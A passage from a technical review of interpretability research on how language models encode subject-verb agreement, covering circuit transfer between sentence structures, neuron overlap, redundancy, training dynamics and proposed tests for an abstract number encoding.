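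Values from the other structures work better in simple sentences than simple agreement's own values, which suggests that simple agreement doesn't use a different code. More likely, the circuit's activations carry a weaker signal in simple sentences. When the verb comes directly after the subject, the model already has the subject's number at the position where it predicts the verb, so the head has less information to carry. This explanation fits the finding that the circuit is less necessary for simple agreement. It also fits the different layer patterns that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2 for subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it.

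The circuit fails most clearly on sentences with an adverb, such as "the guard near the doctors often", where its sufficiency drops to 42%. Patching the circuit reduces the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still prefers the verb that fits the original subject. The model handles the adverb well, with a slightly larger gap than without it, so it must be using components outside the circuit. Five other changes, such as adding an adjective or starting the sentence with "at the office", left sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

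Yao and colleagues suggest that the readout neurons may work only for predictions that follow a noun phrase. The last word doesn't have to be a noun, since the circuit works after "the guard that the doctor liked", a complete noun phrase that ends in a verb. The word "often", however, belongs to what comes after the noun phrase, so the readout neurons may depend on the model having just reached the end of the subject phrase. One could test this by keeping the subject neurons and the head and searching for other readout neurons that act after adverbs. If such neurons exist, the model carries number in the same way in both cases but has more than one way of turning it into a verb form.

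Transfer was less successful in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025), which shows how much the sentences used to find a circuit matter. The paper found 12 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that chose the right verb after a single name, such as "Alice", 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model. After two names, as in "Alice and Bob", even an expanded set of 23 heads was right only 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model. But every sentence used to find the original 12 heads had a singular subject, so heads that favour singular verbs would have done well on them. Africa also warns against drawing conclusions from the poor results, because the search added heads one at a time and could miss heads that only work in combination.

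### How the circuit changed during training

Yao and colleagues also followed pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, with different random seeds, through 143,000 training steps. After 256 and 512 steps, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. Every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because a pair counts only if the model chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and fell to 91.7% by the end of training, while the median agreement gap hardly changed.

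The number of neurons involved changed greatly over the same period. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many of the top ones they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed, pythia-1b | Subject neurons needed, pythia-410m | Early main head, pythia-1b | Final main head, pythia-1b |
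|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 49.4% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The pythia-410m column gives the median of eight models, leaving out two that had sudden setbacks in training. Most neurons in the smaller sets at later checkpoints were already in the larger, earlier sets. In pythia-1b, for example, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Many of these neurons first passed number information through a head in layer 15 and later through the one in layer 13. In pythia-410m, the most important head changed in six of the ten models, and none of the ten had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

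One of the two models with setbacks kept its ability to handle agreement, but none of the 12 subject neurons it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. The other lost much of its accuracy and had to relearn agreement. It needed 35 neurons at step 50,000 and 255 at the end, with only one neuron in both sets.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also followed agreement circuits through the training of Pythia models. According to Yao and colleagues, it found that the overall algorithm stayed stable, while the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that carried it out could change. The newer experiments show that individual neurons change too.

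Comparing random and final weights can't show whether overlap appeared together with agreement. The models at step 512 would be a useful early baseline because they have learned a preference for singular verbs but not the agreement rule.

The falling number of neurons also complicates measuring overlap during training, for example by comparing the top 30 neurons for each structure. At step 2,000, hundreds of neurons contribute to agreement in pythia-1b, and noise may largely determine which 30 make each list. By the end of training, about 30 neurons account for half of the effect, so the lists should be much more reliable. Measured overlap between structures could therefore rise during training even if they had shared all their neurons from the start. Measuring split-half overlap at each checkpoint would reveal this.

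Yao and colleagues tested transfer only with the final circuit of pythia-1b. We therefore don't know whether the large early circuit already worked across structures or whether the model first learned each structure separately. Finding a circuit at step 2,000 and testing it on relative clauses would help answer this.

### Shared features in other models

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had compared agreement circuits across structures in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They used the latents of sparse autoencoders, which they call features, instead of neurons. For each of four structures, they estimated how much each feature at each word position affected the model's preference for the correct verb form, and kept the features whose effects were above a threshold. To test a circuit, they set each component outside it to that component's average value and measured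 how much of the preference remained. Fewer than 100 features and autoencoder error terms preserved most of the preference, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause has two pathways. In one, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move information about the subject's number to the end of the phrase. Pythia-1b may do something similar, since by the end of training its layer-13 head reads number from the preposition as well as the subject.

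The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85% of their features, too many to be due to chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. But Marks and colleagues had used a high threshold to keep the relative-clause circuit small enough to inspect, and its 86 nodes preserved only 21% of the model's preference. The overlap was therefore measured among the strongest features, some of which act at the subject, before the input shows which structure will follow.

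Marks and colleagues found less overlap with simple agreement and with agreement inside a relative clause, as Finlayson and colleagues had in GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Marks and colleagues used a threshold twice as high for these two structures. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit, which can share only some of a larger circuit's features. They also counted features at different word positions separately, and simple sentences have fewer positions. Moving features from one structure's circuit into another would be a better test, as it was in pythia-1b.

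Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the large number of neurons in the earlier comparison was mostly due to the choice of activations. For the same four structures in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of activations inside the feed-forward blocks were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of the blocks' outputs. About 200 of these inner neurons, found with Relevance Patching, preserved nearly all of the model's preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The choice of activations may also help explain why Mueller and colleagues, who counted coordinates of vectors as wide as a layer's output, found that agreement over a distance involved most of XGLM's neurons. Arora and colleagues found and tested a circuit for each structure separately, so their results don't show whether the 200 neurons for one structure would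 work in another.

### Transfer between filler-gap constructions

The same kind of test has shown sharing in another part of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions in which a phrase has moved away from its verb, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "it was the boy that the man liked". The model should predict no object after "liked" in that sentence, but it should predict one, such as "him", after the matching "I know that the man liked".

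Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a direction in the activations instead of selecting neurons. If b is the activation vector in a sentence without a moved phrase, s the vector in a sentence with one, and a the learned direction (a vector of length 1), the intervention replaces b with

b + [(s − b) · a] a.

This gives b the same value as s along the direction a and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts a until the model continues the first sentence as if it were the second. The researchers scored the result by how far the intervention moved the log ratio of the two continuations' probabilities, which is the numerator of the sufficiency score.

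They trained directions on all but one of the constructions, then tested those directions on both the training constructions and the one left out. The table shows average scores for pythia-1.4b, calculated from their regression results.

| Position of the intervention | Constructions used in training | Construction left out |
|---|---|---|
| Moved phrase, such as "who" | 2.60 | 1.26 |
| "the" | 3.26 | 2.14 |
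| "man" | 2.29 | 1.45 |
| "liked" | 9.32 | 8.80 |

At the verb, almost all of the effect transfers to a new construction, and the small shortfall isn't statistically significant. At the moved phrase, less than half of the effect transfers. The model may process the constructions somewhat differently at first and more similarly by the time it predicts whether an object will follow. Results were similar for pythia-2.8b and pythia-6.9b.

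A direction that only made a full stop more likely would also transfer between many of these constructions. Boguraev and colleagues checked for this with a control that had the same two continuations but no moved phrase, and compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't. Their other control was subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "the boy that the man liked is". The directions transferred much less to both controls than to the construction left out, so the model doesn't reuse one direction for every long-distance relation between words.

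Transfer was weaker when one moved phrase referred to a person and the other to a thing, as with "who" and "what". At the verb, the average score was 11.2 when both were people or both were things and 6.9 otherwise, a much larger difference than between familiar and new constructions. The grammatical relation is the same in both cases, so the model's encoding isn't purely grammatical. Directions learned in sentences with one clause also transferred poorly to parts of sentences with two.

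Transfer may depend on how much text a model has seen. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the experiment with a model the size of GPT-2 Small trained on about 100 million words. They used only questions and sentences like "the author, the teacher liked". Directions trained and tested on the same construction scored 10.6 on questions and 9.8 on the other construction. Directions trained on questions scored 6.2 on the other construction, or 63% of the same-construction score. Those trained on the other construction scored 7.8 on questions, or 74%. Desai and Nair conclude that the model learns representations specific to each construction instead of a single general one. But around two thirds of the effect transferred, so the two constructions must also have a good deal in common.

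## Does overlap show that the representation is abstract?

The argument from shared neurons to an abstract representation has three premises:

1. The neurons with the highest scores for a sentence structure are ones that the model uses for agreement in that structure.
2. Different structures share more of these neurons than chance, common words or unrelated tasks can explain.
3. A neuron that matters for agreement in two structures does the same job in both, namely carrying the subject's number.

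The conclusion is that the model has one encoding of the subject's grammatical number and uses it in every sentence structure. Better scores and baselines can support the first two premises, but counting shared neurons cannot establish the third, which is about what the neurons do.

Mueller and colleagues took the sharing between structures as evidence for "an abstract notion of syntactic agreement" alongside specialised neurons. The shared neurons seemed more general than any one structure. They also seemed more specific than neurons that predict likely words, because they were missing from the lists for the control tasks. Mueller and colleagues acknowledged that this isn't conclusive evidence that the neurons specialise in syntax, and cited other probing and behavioural studies for support.

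Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude instead that agreement is "a meaningful functional category" for language models. They reason like neuroscientists, who infer that two tasks probably share some processing if both activate a brain region that a third task does not. This is a weaker claim than that the representation is abstract, because subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement could use the same units without using a single encoding of number. It therefore needs only a weaker version of the third premise.

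### What else could the shared neurons be doing?

Choosing a verb form requires identifying the subject and whether it is plural. Some neurons might just detect plural nouns, whether or not the noun is the subject. They would respond to "guards" in "the guards near the doctor" and to "doctors" in "the guard near the doctors". Since every structure has a subject noun, these neurons would be on the list for every structure, even if the model identified the subject differently in each one. They would also help with "these books" and "themselves", which fits the finding that different kinds of agreement share neurons.

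The ten subject neurons in pythia-1b are plural detectors of this sort. An attention head, not these neurons, selects the right noun. Yao and colleagues replaced only the information that this head takes from one word at a time. Replacing what it takes from the subject had 38% of the effect of swapping the subject, compared with 18% for the preposition and less than 2% for the attractor. Hardly any of the subject's number therefore reaches the verb through the attractor. A list of neurons at the subject can show that the model has a common way of encoding plural nouns, but not that it has a common way of finding subjects.

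Other neurons might only affect the verb ending. A model could find the subject by a different method in each of three structures, then activate the same neurons to promote "are" over "is". We would then expect high overlap in the late layers and low overlap earlier. Finlayson and colleagues found almost no overlap in DistilGPT-2's last layer, but they may have changed neurons at the subject's position, where a last-layer change can't affect a later verb. A better test would use phrases like "if I were you", where the verb is "were" although the subject is singular. Neurons that only promote forms like "were" should matter there too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activations after the verb, so the units they selected can't be determining its ending. Some of those units may respond to agreement errors instead.

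If shared vocabulary explains the overlap, the overlap should disappear when each structure has its own nouns and verbs. When Mueller and colleagues changed the words within a structure, the overlap fell but did not disappear, and the circuit in pythia-1b worked with new nouns and verbs. The 13.3% overlap between agreement and word substitutions in the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues could be an underestimate. They built the substitution lists from about 1,000 sentence pairs, 15 for each grammatical pattern and type of substitution, whereas each agreement list came from a single pattern. Substitutions made only in agreement sentences might select more of the agreement units.

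A neuron can also serve several unrelated functions. It might encode the subject's number when an adverb follows the subject, but mark the start of the clause when a relative clause follows. Both functions could affect the verb, so the neuron would be on both lists. In that case, changing the shared neurons should alter more than the verb's number.

Antverg and Belinkov measured such side effects for several grammatical properties in multilingual BERT. To change a word's gender, for example, they calculated the difference between the average activations for masculine and feminine words and added a multiple of it to the highest-ranked neurons. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word in the other gender. For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing 50 neurons made 49% of the predictions wrong. In 37% of all predictions, the model gave the right word in the wrong gender, so about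 a quarter of the errors were of another kind. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that their ranking finds neurons the model uses for the property, but also some it uses for other properties. The size of the changes may have caused some of these errors, since the top neurons were moved by up to eight times the difference between the averages.

They also found that the neurons most useful to a probe differed from those that had the most effect when changed. A ranking based on a probabilistic classifier did well when a probe could use only a few neurons, but usually did worst when they changed the neurons inside the model. Mueller and colleagues cited this problem as a reason to rank neurons by their causal effects. More recently, Arora and colleagues found that some individual neurons have specific and powerful roles. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of the state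 containing Dallas?", they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by rescaling one neuron inside a feed-forward block.

### Several copies of the same information

Redundancy can make the overlap between two structures misleadingly high or low. Suppose a model stores whether the subject is singular or plural in 12 neurons that always carry the same signal. Two structures that use this information may share all 12, which would look extensive even though the neurons carry only one piece of information. But if the model uses one copy after an adverb and another after a relative clause, the two structures may share no neurons even though they use the same information. Mueller and colleagues said it was unclear how much of the overlap they found was due to redundancy.

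Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found substantial redundancy in BERT. They split each word's 768 activations in layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half contained about the word's depth in the sentence's syntactic tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like the bit), the second half 2.6, and both together 2.7. If the halves had contained different information, the total would have been 4.8. The first half therefore added only about 0.1 nats to the second.

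If a model stores more than one copy of the same information, a probe may learn to read one copy while the model relies on another. Changing the activations that the probe reads then has no effect on the model's output. Tucker and colleagues solved this by hiding a random part of the activations from the probe at each training step, so it had to learn to use every copy.

They tested the method on sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The verb should be plural if "the girl and the dog" is its subject, but singular if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched one structure or the other. With an ordinary probe for word depth, this had little or no effect on the verbs BERT predicted. With the new probe, BERT's predictions shifted towards plural verbs for the first structure and singular verbs for the second. This is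 evidence that the verb form BERT predicts depends on sentence structure. Neurons that only detect plural nouns couldn't explain that dependence.

Pythia-1b may become less redundant as it trains. Some of the hundreds of subject neurons it needed early in training may have carried the same signal, although they could also have carried information about different nouns.

### An example with two neurons

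An example with two neurons is enough to show that overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for a common encoding. Let z₁ and z₂ be the neurons' activations, and let the model's preference be the log of the ratio of the plural verb's probability to the singular verb's, so that a positive value favours the plural.

| Model | Structure | Singular subject (z₁, z₂) | Plural subject (z₁, z₂) | Preference |
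|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adverb | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | z₁ + z₂ |
| A | Relative clause | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | z₁ − z₂ |
| B | Adverb | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | z₁ + z₂ |
| B | Relative clause | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | z₁ + z₂ |

In model A, the preference is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones in both structures. Giving either neuron its plural value in a singular sentence raises the preference from −2 to 0. Both neurons therefore have the same NIE in both structures, e² − 1 (about 6.4), and the overlap is 100%. But the structures use different codes. Inserting both plural values from the adverb sentence, (1, 1), into the relative-clause sentence gives a preference of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model favours neither verb.

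In model B, only z₁ matters after an adverb and only z₂ matters after a relative clause, so the overlap is zero. But later layers calculate the preference in the same way in both structures. Inserting the values (1, 0) from the plural adverb sentence into the relative-clause sentence gives a preference of 1, as a plural subject would. The sum z₁ + z₂ therefore encodes number in the same way in both structures, although the information comes from a different neuron in each.

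Lasri and colleagues found something similar to model A in BERT, but between nouns and verbs instead of between structures. The directions their probes used to read number from nouns and from verbs were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular after that. They trained a series of probes and removed the direction each one used, until no linear probe could recover number. Removing the noun directions at the subject damaged agreement, while removing the verb directions there did not. At the masked verb, removing the verb directions damaged agreement and removing the noun directions did not.

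We can't tell from these results whether the model uses the same code for different sentence structures, because Lasri and colleagues trained their probes on Wikipedia sentences with many structures mixed together. Removing several directions could have erased several structure-specific codes. Learning the directions from one structure and removing them in another would distinguish a shared code from structure-specific ones.

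### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Describing the same activations with different coordinates completely changes the overlap in both models but leaves their predictions the same. Let u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂. In model A, only u affects the verb after an adverb and only v affects it after a relative clause, so the overlap falls from 100% to zero. In model B, only u affects the verb in either structure, so the overlap rises from zero to 100%.

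The choice of coordinates for a layer's output is largely arbitrary. One could rotate the coordinates, adjust the weights that write to and read from them, and get a model that makes the same predictions. The neurons inside a feed-forward block are less arbitrary because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the result. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why they found much smaller agreement circuits inside these blocks than in the blocks' outputs. Overlap between neurons inside the blocks is therefore more meaningful than overlap between coordinates of a layer's output. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured overlap in layer outputs, and they acknowledge that other coordinates might reveal structure their analysis missed.

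Nothing in the architecture requires the subject's grammatical number to align with individual coordinates of a layer's output. The coordinates aren't completely arbitrary in practice, though, because massive activations occur in only a few of them.

### Searching for a direction instead of neurons

Distributed alignment search, which Boguraev and colleagues used for filler-gap constructions, avoids this dependence on coordinates. It learns the direction along which swapping activations between two sentences best changes the model's prediction. If we rotate the coordinates, the best direction rotates with them.

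The method would give the right answer in both examples. In model B, a direction learned from both structures together points along (1, 1), and moving the plural value along it changes the preference from −1 to 1 in both structures. In model A, no single direction works fully in both structures. The best direction for adverb sentences is again (1, 1), but moving the plural value along it from an adverb sentence into a relative-clause sentence changes (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The preference stays at −2, which shows that the second structure uses a different code.

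Yao and colleagues first applied this search to every layer of pythia-1b. In each layer, a single direction captured the subject's number, but that direction appeared to change from layer to layer as the feed-forward blocks added more information about number.

A learned direction can still change the verb when the model doesn't use that direction to transmit number. Suppose that z₁ carries the subject's number but later layers don't use it, while z₂ is the same for every subject but would affect the verb if it changed. The search could choose the direction (1, 1). Copying the value along this direction from the plural sentence would then change both neurons, and the change in z₂ would change the verb. If we instead replaced both neurons with their values from the plural sentence, z₂ would stay the same and the effect would disappear. A direction that has a much larger effect than the full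 replacement is therefore suspicious. In pythia-1b's main attention head, the learned direction had 71% of the effect of swapping the subject and the head's whole output had 68%, so any such problem is probably small there.

### One mechanism or two?

Mueller and colleagues left open whether the different layer patterns for adjacent and separated subjects come from one encoding of number used in different ways or from two mechanisms. They suggested adapting a method used in research on factual knowledge to separate the parts of a model that retrieve a fact from the parts that express it.

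In models that process text from left to right, such as XGLM, the activations at the subject can't depend on what follows, so any difference between the mechanisms must be in how the model uses those activations. The model could still store grammatical number twice at the subject, once for predicting the next word and once for attention heads to retrieve later. The LSTMs that Lakretz and colleagues studied have a similar division, with separate short-range and long-range units.

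In pythia-1b, values from one kind of sentence control the verb in the other, although values from simple sentences have a weaker effect. This shouldn't happen if the model stores number in two unrelated codes, so it supports a common code for the part of the computation that Yao and colleagues tested. Since the circuit works poorly after an adverb, one encoding with several readouts fits the results better than two independent mechanisms.

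The route by which number reaches the verb may also differ between structures. Lasri and colleagues studied this route in BERT by blocking attention. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the verb's position could not attend directly to the subject, and by up to 40 when no word could. Much of the information therefore travels through other words. Pythia-1b also sends some of it through the preposition. In "the athlete confuses", a left-to-right model needs no such route, because it predicts the verb at the subject itself. So the two layer patterns could arise from different routes even if the representation is the same.

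### What agreement errors reveal

A model's mistakes can show which shortcuts it relies on. Attractors would not affect a model that always identified the subject correctly, but one that matched the verb to the latest noun would make errors after "the slogan on the posters". It would still get "like" right in "the friend that the lawyers like", because the attractor, "friend", comes before the subject, "lawyers".

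Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested 11 models with 124 million to 4 billion weights on both kinds of sentence. They compared words' surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of their probability, with how long people took to read them. In sentences such as "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed", the verb had an average surprisal of 5.5 bits when it was grammatical and 11.3 bits when it was not. Changing "poster" to "posters" lowered the surprisal of the ungrammatical "were" by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as likely. When the subject was plural, changing the second noun from plural to singular lowered the surprisal of the ungrammatical "was" by only about 0.4 bits.

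Plural detectors could explain this difference, because a plural attractor activates them and adds a misleading signal, while a singular attractor adds nothing. Human readers also show a clear attractor effect only with singular subjects.

For verbs inside relative clauses, the models' predictions differed markedly from one another, and none reproduced the human pattern, which was the same in both constructions. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process agreement. The results also suggest that whatever makes models vulnerable to attractors depends on the sentence structure. The models' failure to match people isn't in itself evidence against an abstract representation, since a model that applied the rule perfectly would also fail to make human errors.

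Early in training, the models that Michaelov and Arnett studied relied on shortcuts, such as matching the verb to the preceding noun. This shortcut appeared later for verbs whose singular form has two tokens. To predict the ending of such a verb, the model has to look two tokens back to find the noun. A model that gradually learns longer word sequences would show this delay.

A model can use shortcuts and still have a common encoding. All the remaining errors of the fully trained pythia-1b are in sentences where the attractor and the subject differ in number, yet one small circuit in this model controls the verb across several structures. The model may encode number the same way each time but sometimes retrieve it from the wrong noun.

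### What would demonstrate abstraction?

A convincing experiment would identify a direction or a set of neurons in some structures and test it in others. It would also have to show that the direction or neurons track the number of the verb's subject and don't just respond to any plural noun. "The farmer that the parents love confuses" is a good test sentence because its two verbs have different subjects, one singular and one plural.

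| Test | Result if the encoding is abstract | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the attractor's number but not the subject's | The encoded value just before the verb stays the same | Neurons that respond to any plural noun |
| Read the encoding before each verb in "the farmer that the parents love confuses" | It gives the number of "parents", then of "farmer" | One fixed choice of noun for the whole sentence |
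| Insert values from a different structure with different nouns and verbs | The verb changes about as much as with values from the same structure | Different codes for different structures, or shared vocabulary |
| Use a past-tense verb, as in "the girls near the boy hurt", and change the encoded number | The model switches between "themselves" and "herself" | Neurons that only choose a verb ending |
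| Compare the model's other predictions before and after the change | The verb changes its form but remains the same verb | Neurons with several unrelated functions |
| Remove the encoding | The preference for the right verb form disappears in every structure | Other copies that the model also uses |
| Repeat the search in an untrained network | The search finds nothing that transfers to new structures | Effects created by the search itself |

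The "themselves" test could fail even if the model has an abstract encoding for verbs, because it might handle reflexive pronouns separately. Failure in the third test would be much stronger evidence against an abstract encoding, provided that the model handles the new structure well and values from that structure itself change the verb. Yao and colleagues got a positive result on a version of this test for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, but they used the same nouns and verbs in each structure and never required the model to track two subjects at once.
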